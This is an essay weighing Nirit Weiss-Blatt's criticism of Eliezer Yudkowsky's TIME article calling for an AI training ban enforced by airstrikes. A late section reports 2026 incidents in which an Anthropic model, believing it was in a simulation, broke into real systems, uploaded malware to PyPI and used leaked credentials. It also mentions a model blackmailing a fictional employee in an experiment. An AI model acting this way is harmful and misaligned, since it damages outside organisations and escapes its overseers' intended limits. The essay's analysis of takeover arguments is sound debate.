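# Nirit Weiss-Blatt on Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Shut It All Down" article in TIME

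## The TIME article and the two writers

TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's opinion article, "Shut It All Down" for short, on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky is an American researcher and writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In the article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, and wrote that governments should be ready to enforce the halt with airstrikes on datacenters. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who studies how the press covers technology, has cited the article from April 2023 to April 2026 as proof that the movement that warns of extinction from AI is extremist and that respected media spread its views.

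Weiss-Blatt is not known to have published a stand-alone rebuttal of the article. She responds to it in passages of longer pieces, and Yudkowsky's defence of it addresses critics in general without naming her. They disagree about whether the article advocated violence and whether news outlets gave a fringe view more reach and standing than it had before, a process called media amplification.

### The two writers

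Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. In its staff biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, MIRI calls him a founding researcher of the field and credits him with helping to bring the topic of AI extinction risk to mainstream audiences. He left school in the eighth grade and taught himself. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a web forum on human reasoning that became the main meeting place of the "rationalist" community. He has also written a Harry Potter fan-fiction novel meant to teach human reasoning. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

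People who introduce Yudkowsky choose which facts to mention according to what they think of him. In the film review *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) calls him "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". TIME's editors introduced him in 2023 as a decision theorist who led research at MIRI, had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do about anything a human mind can), and was widely regarded as a founder of the field. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete.

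His alarm is also the official position of his institute, MIRI. *The Problem* (2024) gives the view of MIRI's research scientists that smarter-than-human AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops it this decade. They do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. This danger is usually called existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

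Weiss-Blatt came to the subject from studying the press. She has a doctorate in communication, and her dissertation was on how technology bloggers pass on information and help set the news agenda. She writes in *About me* that she worked in public relations, then from 2010 to 2017 as a technology journalist and later deputy editor, and then held a research fellowship at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School. Her book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, is about when and why press coverage of the big technology companies turned from admiration to hostility, and how the companies responded. For the book, she tracked peaks of coverage with media-monitoring software, analysed the companies' statements during scandals, and interviewed journalists and public relations people.

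She has written for the technology site Techdirt since April 2021 and has run a newsletter, "AI Panic", since September 2023. By "AI panic" she means public alarm about AI that she considers out of proportion to the evidence. "Panic-as-a-Business" is her charge that some people make their living and raise money by spreading that alarm. She uses "AI doomer", usually with hostility, for someone who says that advanced AI will probably wipe out humanity. Sixteen days after the TIME article came out, Weiss-Blatt (2023) listed Yudkowsky among the doomers, with the airstrike phrase in the middle of his name. Her research is on journalism and corporate communication, so she has some authority on how an idea spreads through the news but less on whether it is true.

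### The six-month pause letter

Yudkowsky wrote the article in response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter is dated 22 March on the institute's page, but Yudkowsky, writing on 29 March, described it as published that day. The institute later explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended.

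The institute's reason was that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It warned of familiar dangers, such as machine-made propaganda and job losses. It also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation. Labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with independent audits. Meanwhile, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulators, legal liability for harm and tracking large pools of computing power. The page now shows 31,810 signatures.

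The open letter's request was narrow, as the Future of Life Institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after Yudkowsky's article. The pause would bind only the very few organisations able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. Other research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. The institute suggested defining "more powerful" by a threshold on the total computation used in a training run, because most researchers accept that figure as a good proxy for a model's power. It answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

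An indefinite halt needs a plan for countries that refuse to join, and the passages that made Yudkowsky's article famous are his attempt to supply one. A six-month pause can do without such a plan because a country that refused would not have time to profit from it.

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter calling for one. He had not signed because he thought the letter understated how serious the situation was and asked for too little to solve it.

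### Why he expects everyone to die

TIME published Yudkowsky's (2023) article under the headline *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The sentence "Shut it all down" also appears on its own line near the end.

The institute had written of AI that was becoming "human-competitive". Yudkowsky replied that the important question was what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans. He thought that a lab might cross the critical line without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance where it lies. If anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result is that every person on Earth dies. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen".

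Yudkowsky granted that people could in principle build an AI that cares about them and about sentient life generally, but he argued that nobody knows how, and he doubted that anyone could do it with current systems. He described these systems as "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", meaning the millions or billions of numerical settings inside a neural network, which its makers can adjust but cannot interpret. Without that knowledge, he argued, they would probably build an AI that does not do what they want and does not care whether they live. Such an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could have a use for the atoms they are made of.

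Yudkowsky expected humanity to be totally defeated in a conflict with a superhuman AI. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, and to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He asked readers to picture an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed. He argued that an AI need not stay confined to computers, because some laboratories will make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email. An AI with an internet connection could use these laboratories to build artificial life forms, and then its own means of manufacture.

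The argument is compressed, even for a magazine. The chess and history comparisons illustrate what happens when a much stronger side fights a weaker one, but they do not establish that an AI would become that much stronger or end up opposed to people. For that, the reader has to rely on Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to instil the right aims, and on his report that many researchers "steeped in these issues" share his expectation. He was writing an appeal, and he makes the longer case in his other work. But everything he went on to propose depends on extinction being nearly certain. A reader who puts the chance at five or ten per cent could accept much of the reasoning and still think the remedy is worse than the risk.

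Yudkowsky also thought that no one had a plan. OpenAI said it intended to have some future AI do the alignment work, which he thought should be enough to make any sensible person panic. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all, according to him. He also had a separate moral worry that companies may one day create conscious minds and own them, since no one can tell whether an AI system is aware of itself. He said the danger to humanity does not depend on this.

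Yudkowsky argues that a short pause would not allow enough time to make superhuman AI safe, even if "safe" means only that it does not kill literally everyone. More than sixty years passed between the first studies of artificial intelligence and the capabilities of 2023, and he says safety could reasonably take at least half as long. That is thirty years, or sixty times the six-month pause proposed in the letter.

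The work would also have to succeed at the first critical attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build better the next time. With a superhuman AI, Yudkowsky wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". He thought that success on the first real try was an extraordinary demand in any science, and that AGI research did not meet even the standards of ordinary bridge-building.

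According to Yudkowsky, researchers who fear a catastrophe carry on because each believes that resigning would achieve nothing, since others would continue. Economists call this a collective action problem, and the usual solution is a rule that binds everyone at once. Yudkowsky wanted the rest of humanity to impose one. He took some hope from friends' reports that people outside the industry tend to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first hear of the danger.

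### The measures

The first item on Yudkowsky's list of what "would actually need to be done" is an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. If the United States moved first, China would need to see that the aim was to prevent a technology that would kill people in both countries, not to gain an advantage. He could imagine one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it could talk or plan. He would drop that exception if it complicated matters.

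Next he would close all the large GPU clusters, which are groups of specialised chips that work together to train and run AI models. This goes well beyond the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which left existing products alone, because many of those products run on such clusters.

He would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He would lower the cap over the years because, as researchers find more efficient algorithms, a dangerous model may take less computing power to train.

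Yudkowsky proposed two further measures to stop people from getting round the rules. Governments should make immediate multinational agreements to keep forbidden work from moving to another country, and they should track every GPU sold. Both ideas were close to the open letter, which had called for a government moratorium as a fallback and for oversight of large pools of computing power. Up to this point, Yudkowsky was asking for a much longer and stricter version of what thousands of people had just signed.

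### Airstrikes and nuclear risk

The sentence that critics quote comes directly after the one on tracking chips. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence services report that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He did not define "rogue datacenter" in TIME, but the condition shows that he mainly meant a facility that breaks the moratorium in a country that never accepted it. The armed forces of states would carry out the strike. He did not ask private citizens to do anything of the kind, and he named no existing datacenter as a target.

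In her 2026 piece, Weiss-Blatt calls the article "notorious" and shortens the sentence to its last few words. This leaves out the agreement, the country outside it and the intelligence report, but keeps the main point. Yudkowsky did want governments to accept the risk of war, and he said so in the same sentence.

The nuclear passage comes separately, in the next paragraph. Yudkowsky first asked governments to present nothing as a conflict between national interests, because everyone lives or dies together on this. He then asked them to make explicit in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is what it takes to reduce the danger from large training runs.

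He did not explain in the article how such an exchange might begin. In notes on Twitter over the following two days, he said he had meant retaliation by the other side. He also defended the scheme as lawful force, his term for state coercion that governments announce in advance and that anyone can avoid by obeying the rule. The ranking is the more startling half of the passage, but it follows from his premises, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and he expected superhuman AI to leave none.

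Earlier in the article, Yudkowsky quoted an email his partner wrote on 16 March. She said that a girl named Nina had lost a tooth on the same day that she saw GPT-4's results on standardised tests, and that it was "all going too fast". Yudkowsky returned to Nina at the end of the article, after the nuclear passage. He wrote that policies like these would let him and his partner believe that Nina might live. He thought politicians would adopt something so drastic only once they understood that their own children would otherwise die too.

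## Weiss-Blatt's case that the article is extremist

Weiss-Blatt first set out her case in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, a Techdirt essay published on 14 April 2023. She complained that public debate had gone from a six-month pause to bombing datacenters within a few days. She referred to the TIME article by the phrase about airstrikes instead of its title.

Weiss-Blatt accused Yudkowsky of asking everyone to fear "made-up risks" and an "apocalyptic fantasy" about superhuman intelligence, and then of treating that fantasy as more important to prevent than nuclear war. She wrote that he was openly advocating violent solutions and that "we have officially reached the height of hysteria". Her argument is serious because people know what nuclear weapons do. Anyone who asks governments to accept a higher risk of nuclear war needs very good evidence that the alternative is worse, and she thinks Yudkowsky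 had none.

She quoted two well-known critics for support. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the doomers' rhetoric "dangerous and unethical" and compared their outlook to an apocalyptic religion. Michael Shermer, a science writer known for debunking, told Yudkowsky that people are far more likely to die from lightning, collisions with deer, peanut allergies or nightwear catching fire than from AI.

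Neither quotation does much to answer the article. Shermer was comparing death rates, which are a good guide to recurring dangers but a poor one to something that has never happened and that, on Yudkowsky's account, could happen only once. LeCun is an authority on how these systems work, but in the words Weiss-Blatt quotes he gives a verdict without his reasons. He also worked for a company that builds AI, which should matter to her because she pays so much attention to what people gain from their opinions.

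### The seven criteria

On 2 April 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked whether he counted as a doomer. He doubted that robots would take over but worried that machine-made misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt answered that a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them and has watched or read too much science fiction. The doomer says that AI must be stopped because of its godlike power, that only he and a few "chosen ones" can stop it, and that frightened people should therefore support his work (she added a dollar sign here).

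Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who generally opposes precautionary regulation, added a seventh criterion. He said doomers live in a "tradeoff-free fantasy land" because they rarely discuss how their schemes would work in practice and almost never discuss what society would give up for them. A person has to meet every criterion to qualify. Weiss-Blatt judged that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, met all seven, but that Marcus did not.

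The list is partly a joke, but she drew a conclusion from it, so it should be checked against what Yudkowsky wrote in TIME. He did describe a scenario in which AI kills everyone, but calling it "fake" assumes what she would have to show. Her point about evidence is stronger, because Yudkowsky cited no experiment or study. Most of the facts he did cite were about the companies' attitude, such as a boast by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the new Bing search engine would make Google "come out and show that they can dance". Those facts may show that the companies were careless, but they don't show that a superhuman AI would kill people. To support that claim, he offered analogies and his assertion that many researchers agreed.

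Yudkowsky also meets most of the criterion about stopping AI because of its power, though he never called it godlike and did not think a safe version was impossible in principle.

The article doesn't show how much science fiction Yudkowsky has read. His comparison of AI to an alien civilisation would suit a novel, but it could still be right. In his Twitter notes the next day, he invoked the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, but on a political point, that citizens should admit that law rests on force.

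The criterion about chosen ones fits badly. Yudkowsky wanted governments and "the rest of humanity" to act, and he gave neither himself nor his institute any part in the plan. He claimed to understand the danger better than most people, but not to be the only one who could stop it. Weiss-Blatt herself later helped to publish evidence against applying the criterion to him. In May 2024 she wrote a primer, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, with Thierer and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology. A footnote in it reports that Yudkowsky had already put humanity's chance of survival at zero in April 2022, so he was not offering himself as its saviour.

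Yudkowsky also did not ask TIME's readers for money or name an organisation they could support. Weiss-Blatt's dollar sign is a claim about his motives, and she would need other evidence to establish it.

Thierer's criterion is partly right. Yudkowsky did discuss how his proposal would work, and he named the worst harm it risked, a nuclear exchange. In the Twitter notes he also wrote that an effective treaty may mean "sanctions that will starve families" or a war that kills people outright. He invited critics to argue that the proposal did not justify the force it would require.

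The best of the seven criticisms, which came from Thierer, is that Yudkowsky said almost nothing in TIME about what people would lose in a shutdown. Closing every large GPU cluster would end services that people already used and research that they hoped would cure diseases. Yudkowsky touched on this only in his half-hearted exception for biology. His premises explain the omission, since no medical benefit can outweigh the death of everyone who might receive it. But a reader who is less sure of extinction needs to know what the shutdown would end.

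Since Weiss-Blatt requires all seven, the article alone would not make Yudkowsky a doomer by her definition. She was classifying Yudkowsky himself and could have drawn on the rest of his career, but she did not do so in the essay.

### Panic-as-a-Business

Weiss-Blatt ranked Yudkowsky below Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had also been telling interviewers that AI frightened him. She regarded Altman's warnings as marketing, since a technology that might remake or destroy the world sounds exciting to invest in and work on. She compared this to the journalist Joseph Bernstein's earlier argument that alarm over Facebook's power to manipulate people helped the company sell advertising, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

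In Weiss-Blatt's view, Altman at least had "actual OpenAI products" to sell, while the worst doomers have only the panic. Her two examples of this "Panic-as-a-Business" were Harris and Yudkowsky, but she devoted most of the space to Harris and gave no figure for what Yudkowsky earned or raised. Twelve days later, in *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business*, a blog post about a video by Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin, Weiss-Blatt (2023) listed three parts of the business, none of them about money: frightening people with a monstrous AI, frightening them with dubious survey statistics, and distracting them from real problems.

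The label partly fits Yudkowsky, who has made his career at a nonprofit that exists because of the danger he warns about. But according to a profile that TIME published later in 2023, he began warning the public only after he had lost hope that researchers would make AI safe in time. He started with a cryptocurrency podcast that February, expecting to be "a tiny voice". A spokesperson also told the magazine that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings, because it expects AI to make ordinary retirement planning pointless. That suggests sincerity, though the policy also saves the institute money. An organisation that only wanted donations would also be unlikely to announce that humanity's chances were zero.

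Other writers still make the charge. After a researcher publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic over his fears about the technology, Tenbarge (2026) wrote in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

The charge of profiteering can be made against true warnings as easily as false ones. A company that calls its technology dangerous can be accused of marketing, and a nonprofit that does so can be accused of fundraising. Weiss-Blatt could reply that she rejects the claim of danger because it has no evidence behind it, and that motive only explains why people keep making it. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the charge of profiteering depend on the charge that there is no evidence.

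### How she has reused the article

In the spring of 2023, the focus of Weiss-Blatt's posts shifted quickly from the doomers to the journalists who covered them. By 10 May she had published *7 Ways AI Media Coverage is Failing Us*. She has kept using the TIME article since, for different purposes.

*2023: The Year of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt's December 2023 review in Techdirt, includes Yudkowsky's article among several extreme opinion pieces. It follows one by Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, who wanted a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the Dune novels. She reduced Yudkowsky's proposals to four short commands, on GPU clusters, training runs, chip tracking and airstrikes, and left out the treaty and the condition attached to the strike. The list shows how far the rhetoric had gone, and she then turned to who was paying for the movement.

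In the 2024 primer, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat Yudkowsky more fairly. They put the article first among their "notable examples of extreme rhetoric", but they quote the passage at length, including the intelligence report and the country outside the agreement. They also grant that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue levelheadedly. They argue that frightening language can push legislators into rules that stifle useful inventions. The passage is startling even at this length, so Weiss-Blatt did not need the shortened version to make her case.

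By December 2024, Weiss-Blatt had made the article part of an account of how AI panic backfired. *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* lists Yudkowsky among the "AI Panic Agents" and then discusses the European Union's AI Act and SB-1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. She concluded that doomers scare people into strict regulation, and that those who listen come to regret it. But she connected these measures with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. She showed no link between Yudkowsky's article and either measure, so her account presents him as an extremist but not as someone who shaped the legislation.

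In a later Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt mentioned nuclear exchange and airstrikes on datacenters as products of a belief that the end justifies the means. She brought up the TIME article again in her April 2026 film review because Yudkowsky appears in the film as a calm expert, and she thought viewers should know what he had advocated elsewhere.

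That is a legitimate use, since an audience asked to trust a witness may want to know that he once proposed airstrikes. But over three years, Weiss-Blatt has gone from arguing against the article to treating it as a fact about Yudkowsky's character. In the Techdirt pieces, she says that there is no evidence, but does not address the steps of his reasoning, such as whether anyone knows how to give an AI the right aims.

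### The charge that there is no evidence

Weiss-Blatt's best work on evidence is about claims made by people other than Yudkowsky. In April 2023 she examined the data behind the popular statistic that half of AI researchers saw at least a ten per cent chance of human extinction from AI. Only 17 per cent of the people contacted had answered the survey. Of the 738 respondents, 149 answered one question about extinction and 162 answered another, and 81 people gave a figure of ten per cent or more. That is about half of those who answered, not half of all AI researchers. The small number of answers matters less than she suggested, because the organisers had put these questions to only some of the respondents. The main weakness is the low response rate, since worried people may have been more likely to reply.

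In the 2026 film review, she made a similar objection to an experiment in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee. An interviewee says in the film that the model learned to do this on its own. Weiss-Blatt answered that the researchers had put it under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. She also quoted the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says that the film's doomers have repeated themselves so often that they no longer notice they have no evidence.

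She published that on 2 April 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

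In September Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. In all four, the testers had set the model a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it one. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

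In July Anthropic had thought these were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. It now concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. The researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious, and its investigators could not trace it to a single root cause.

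Weiss-Blatt's objection to the blackmail experiment is much weaker here. The testers asked for hacking and had removed the usual safeguards, but nobody designed the exercise to make a model attack outsiders. So a flat claim that there is no evidence no longer holds if it covers loss of control, meaning AI systems taking harmful actions their makers neither intended nor foresaw. The incidents also support one step in Yudkowsky's argument, that developers cannot reliably give their systems the aims they want or verify that they have done so.

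For his prediction of extinction to come true, an AI would also have to become far more capable than people, keep acting against them when they tried to stop it, and have the means to kill them all. The four incidents do not establish any of that, still less that extinction is "the obvious thing that would happen". According to Anthropic, the models tried only to solve the exercise, did not coordinate with one another and did not hide what they had done. The company thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four.

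It is unreasonable to demand direct evidence of extinction, since none can exist in advance. But that doesn't justify Yudkowsky's near certainty, and Weiss-Blatt's criticism on this point still holds after the events of 2026. Others have drawn more moderate conclusions from the year's news. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, called for fear and aggressive regulation. Anthropic cited its own findings as one reason to support a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development, which is closer to the Future of Life Institute's letter than to Yudkowsky's worldwide ban.

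## Whether the article called for violence

Weiss-Blatt wrote in April 2023 that Yudkowsky was "explicitly advocating violent solutions to AI". She was right in the ordinary sense of "violent", because he had asked governments to be ready to destroy a building that would probably have people in it. Yudkowsky objects that "violence" makes people think of a mob or an assassin, when he was asking for a treaty. He also complains that his critics attribute to him things he didn't say.

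### How she quotes him

In her 2023 Techdirt essay, Weiss-Blatt quotes Yudkowsky's airstrike phrase exactly. In the next paragraph, she summarizes the move from the open letter to his article as two remarks in quotation marks, the second ending "so data centers should be bombed". Neither remark is a real quotation, and most readers would see that she was mimicking an argument. But her version leaves out who would do the bombing and under what circumstances.

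Weiss-Blatt's year-end reviews are more misleading because they quote Yudkowsky's actual words. In December 2023, she listed four of his commands, but she cut the condition on the airstrike without an ellipsis and capitalized the start of the airstrike phrase, as if it were a whole sentence. A year later she also dropped the command to track chips, leaving three. In either list, only the word "rogue" indicates that the datacenter had broken a rule.

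In the April 2026 film review, Weiss-Blatt quotes the phrase correctly and says that Yudkowsky was addressing governments. But she ends by complaining that Western filmmakers give a platform to advocates of "bombing data centers", words that do not appear in the article. She seems to use the quotation marks for a label, since she also puts them around another interviewee's plan for a twenty-year pause, but many readers will still take the words for a quotation.

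She also writes in the review that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in their book that governments "must bomb labs suspected of developing AI", but she quotes nothing from the book to support this. That policy is much broader than the one Yudkowsky describes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he published after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. He explains that MIRI's draft treaty would gather the chips used for large AIs into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. In his example, force is used only after a government has built an unmonitored datacenter and refused to close it, not merely because a lab is suspected of developing AI.

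Yudkowsky says the quotation "bombing datacenters" is fabricated, and so is a variant about "nuking" them. He says TIME gave him one day to write the article, but that he chose the airstrike phrase carefully so that even out of context it would suggest states defending a ban. He blames the fabrications on some "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and does not name Weiss-Blatt. To their protest that the difference is unimportant, he answers that it must be important if they find it worth lying about.

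Yudkowsky is right that the words are not his, and that a last-resort strike under a treaty is a different policy from bombing datacenters in general. But an airstrike is a kind of bombing, though a newcomer couldn't tell from the phrase that a treaty came first. The accusation of lying doesn't fit Weiss-Blatt well, because she printed his actual words in the same pieces.

### Lawful force

In his 2023 Twitter notes, Yudkowsky said he had written frankly on principle. Besides Heinlein, he credited George Orwell, who had warned that governments win support for brutal policies by describing them vaguely. Yudkowsky wrote that people who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He thought that threatening such things was not very different morally from doing them.

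Yudkowsky did not deny that his treaty relied on force, but he objected to calling that force "violence". He argued that people who say they do not endorse violence do not mean that they want to abolish taxes or forbid anyone to hit a mugger. He added that the legality of force does not determine whether it is right. For example, he thinks restrictive housing rules are wrong, but he would not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them.

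The alliance he had in mind would use only conventional weapons, even against a nuclear power, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the threat spelled out because he believed both world wars began with governments misjudging what others would fight over. In the 2026 essay he adds the example of Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

That essay contains his fullest account of the distinction. He argues that force is tolerable when people can predict and avoid it, and when it comes from a few sources whose rules they can learn. Taxpayers know they can keep the police away by paying their bill, whereas nobody can plan around a stranger with a petrol bomb. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the law, with a new rule that bans everyone from building superintelligence.

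Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, the United States and China would tell it that they were terrified and would destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk.

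But state force is still violence. People call a war violent even when the attacker announced its terms, and a missile would still kill the technicians in the building. Yudkowsky's narrower sense of the word suits a discussion of taxes better than one of airstrikes. Weiss-Blatt's sentence is therefore accurate if "violent" includes military force. It would be false if it meant that he wanted private citizens to attack anyone, but she did not write that.

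A harder problem is that the strike could hit a country that never signed the agreement. A taxpayer lives under the state that taxes him and in a democracy can vote on its laws, whereas North Korea would not have agreed to anything. It could predict the strike and avoid it, but a country can also avoid a predictable invasion by handing over the territory its neighbour demands. Yudkowsky grants that predictable force can be terribly unjust.

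The strike's legality is also doubtful. The United Nations Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it. The signatories would have to persuade others that a datacenter was an attack in the making, or win a Security Council vote that any permanent member could veto. In 2023 Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that what he proposed was "extraordinary". He has shown that the force could be public and conditional, but not that it would be lawful.

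### Precedents

In 2023, Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. Others who debated the article added Israel's 2007 destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor. Neither attack led to a full war, so a state can sometimes destroy a dangerous facility abroad without starting one.

But in both cases, a country that almost certainly had nuclear weapons attacked one that had none, so the attacks didn't carry the risk of nuclear retaliation that Yudkowsky asked governments to accept. Israel also acted alone, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 strike. Historians still disagree about whether that strike slowed Iraq's weapons programme or pushed it into secrecy.

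A more recent case is less encouraging. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran with the stated aim of preventing it from getting nuclear weapons, according to *The AI Industry’s Moment of Gloom, Doom, and Profit* (2026). The next day, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and a third commercial datacenter in Bahrain, X-Risk Daily (2026) reported. No one was enforcing a ban on AI, but the fighting spread to other countries within a day, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

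One critic in 2023 imagined the proposal being applied to the United States. In this scenario, China became convinced that AI would kill everyone and threatened to bomb datacenters in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The critic argued that the Americans would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite further demands, and that they might also speed up their research and hide their datacenters.

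Yudkowsky could answer that his alliance would include both powers and bind its own members first, so it would not be one rival blackmailing another. That answer works well enough if the country outside the alliance is North Korea. But in the 2023 notes, his example of a country that stayed out was Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads and far more reason than North Korea to think an alliance would back down.

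### A worked example

Whether the risk of war is worth taking depends on figures that nobody has, but invented ones can at least show what matters most. Suppose that extinction would kill all 8 billion people and a nuclear war would kill 2 billion. Suppose also that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction without a ban, that a ban would halve that chance, and that enforcing the ban would add a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war.

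The ban then lowers the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, which averts an average of 400 million deaths (5 per cent of 8 billion). The added risk of war adds an average of 80 million deaths (4 per cent of 2 billion). On these numbers the ban is worth it, because it averts five times as many deaths as it causes. The table changes one or more of the inputs, and all its figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.

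| Case | Chance of extinction without a ban | Share of that risk the ban removes | Added chance of nuclear war | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 50% | 4% | 400 million | 80 million |
| Extinction very unlikely | 0.1% | 50% | 4% | 4 million | 80 million |
| Extinction nearly certain | 95% | 50% | 4% | 3.8 billion | 80 million |
| Ban mostly fails | 10% | 5% | 4% | 40 million | 80 million |
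| War much more likely | 10% | 50% | 25% | 400 million | 500 million |
| Extinction nearly certain, ban mostly fails, war much more likely | 95% | 5% | 25% | 380 million | 500 million |

If everything else stays as in the starting case, the ban breaks even when the chance of extinction is 2 per cent. People disagree about the chance of extinction more than any other input. Weiss-Blatt, who sees no evidence of the danger, would put it near zero, and Yudkowsky would put it near 100 per cent. Both can calculate correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the ban, so her complaint about evidence matters more than her complaint about violence.

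But the last row shows that even near certainty is not enough if the ban hardly works and war is likely. Yudkowsky accepts the point about effectiveness. He writes in the essay that a ban has to work everywhere to accomplish anything, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in every other country too. A ban that one large country could ignore would carry the risk of war and save almost nobody.

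The sum leaves out the people who would never be born after an extinction, which counts in favour of the ban, and the medical and other benefits that a shutdown would prevent, which count against it. It depends on spies being able to tell a secret datacenter from a false report. It also treats the inputs as independent, though governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty would probably spend heavily on safety research and try sanctions or a chip embargo before missiles.

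Arithmetic also can't settle whether an alliance may expose billions of people to nuclear war without asking them. Yudkowsky answers that the companies building AI already expose everyone to a worse danger. He thinks international treaties should govern a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet.

### The Kirchner case

Weiss-Blatt's other charge is that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young and anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence", as she told a reporter in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). She gave Yudkowsky as her example of someone who keeps insisting that extinction is imminent.

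Weiss-Blatt had made the argument at length in December 2025, in *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The activist was Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area that blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group said that Kirchner assaulted a member who refused him access to its money, and that he made statements renouncing nonviolence. City Journal reported that he wanted the money for a weapon.

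Stop AI expelled Kirchner, warned the police and the big AI companies, and disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms". On the morning of 21 November 2025, members found his home unlocked and empty. He missed a court hearing that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that he had threatened to go there and "murder people". Weiss-Blatt reports no attack on the company's staff. According to Goldman, Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, and RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) described him on 1 May as still at large.

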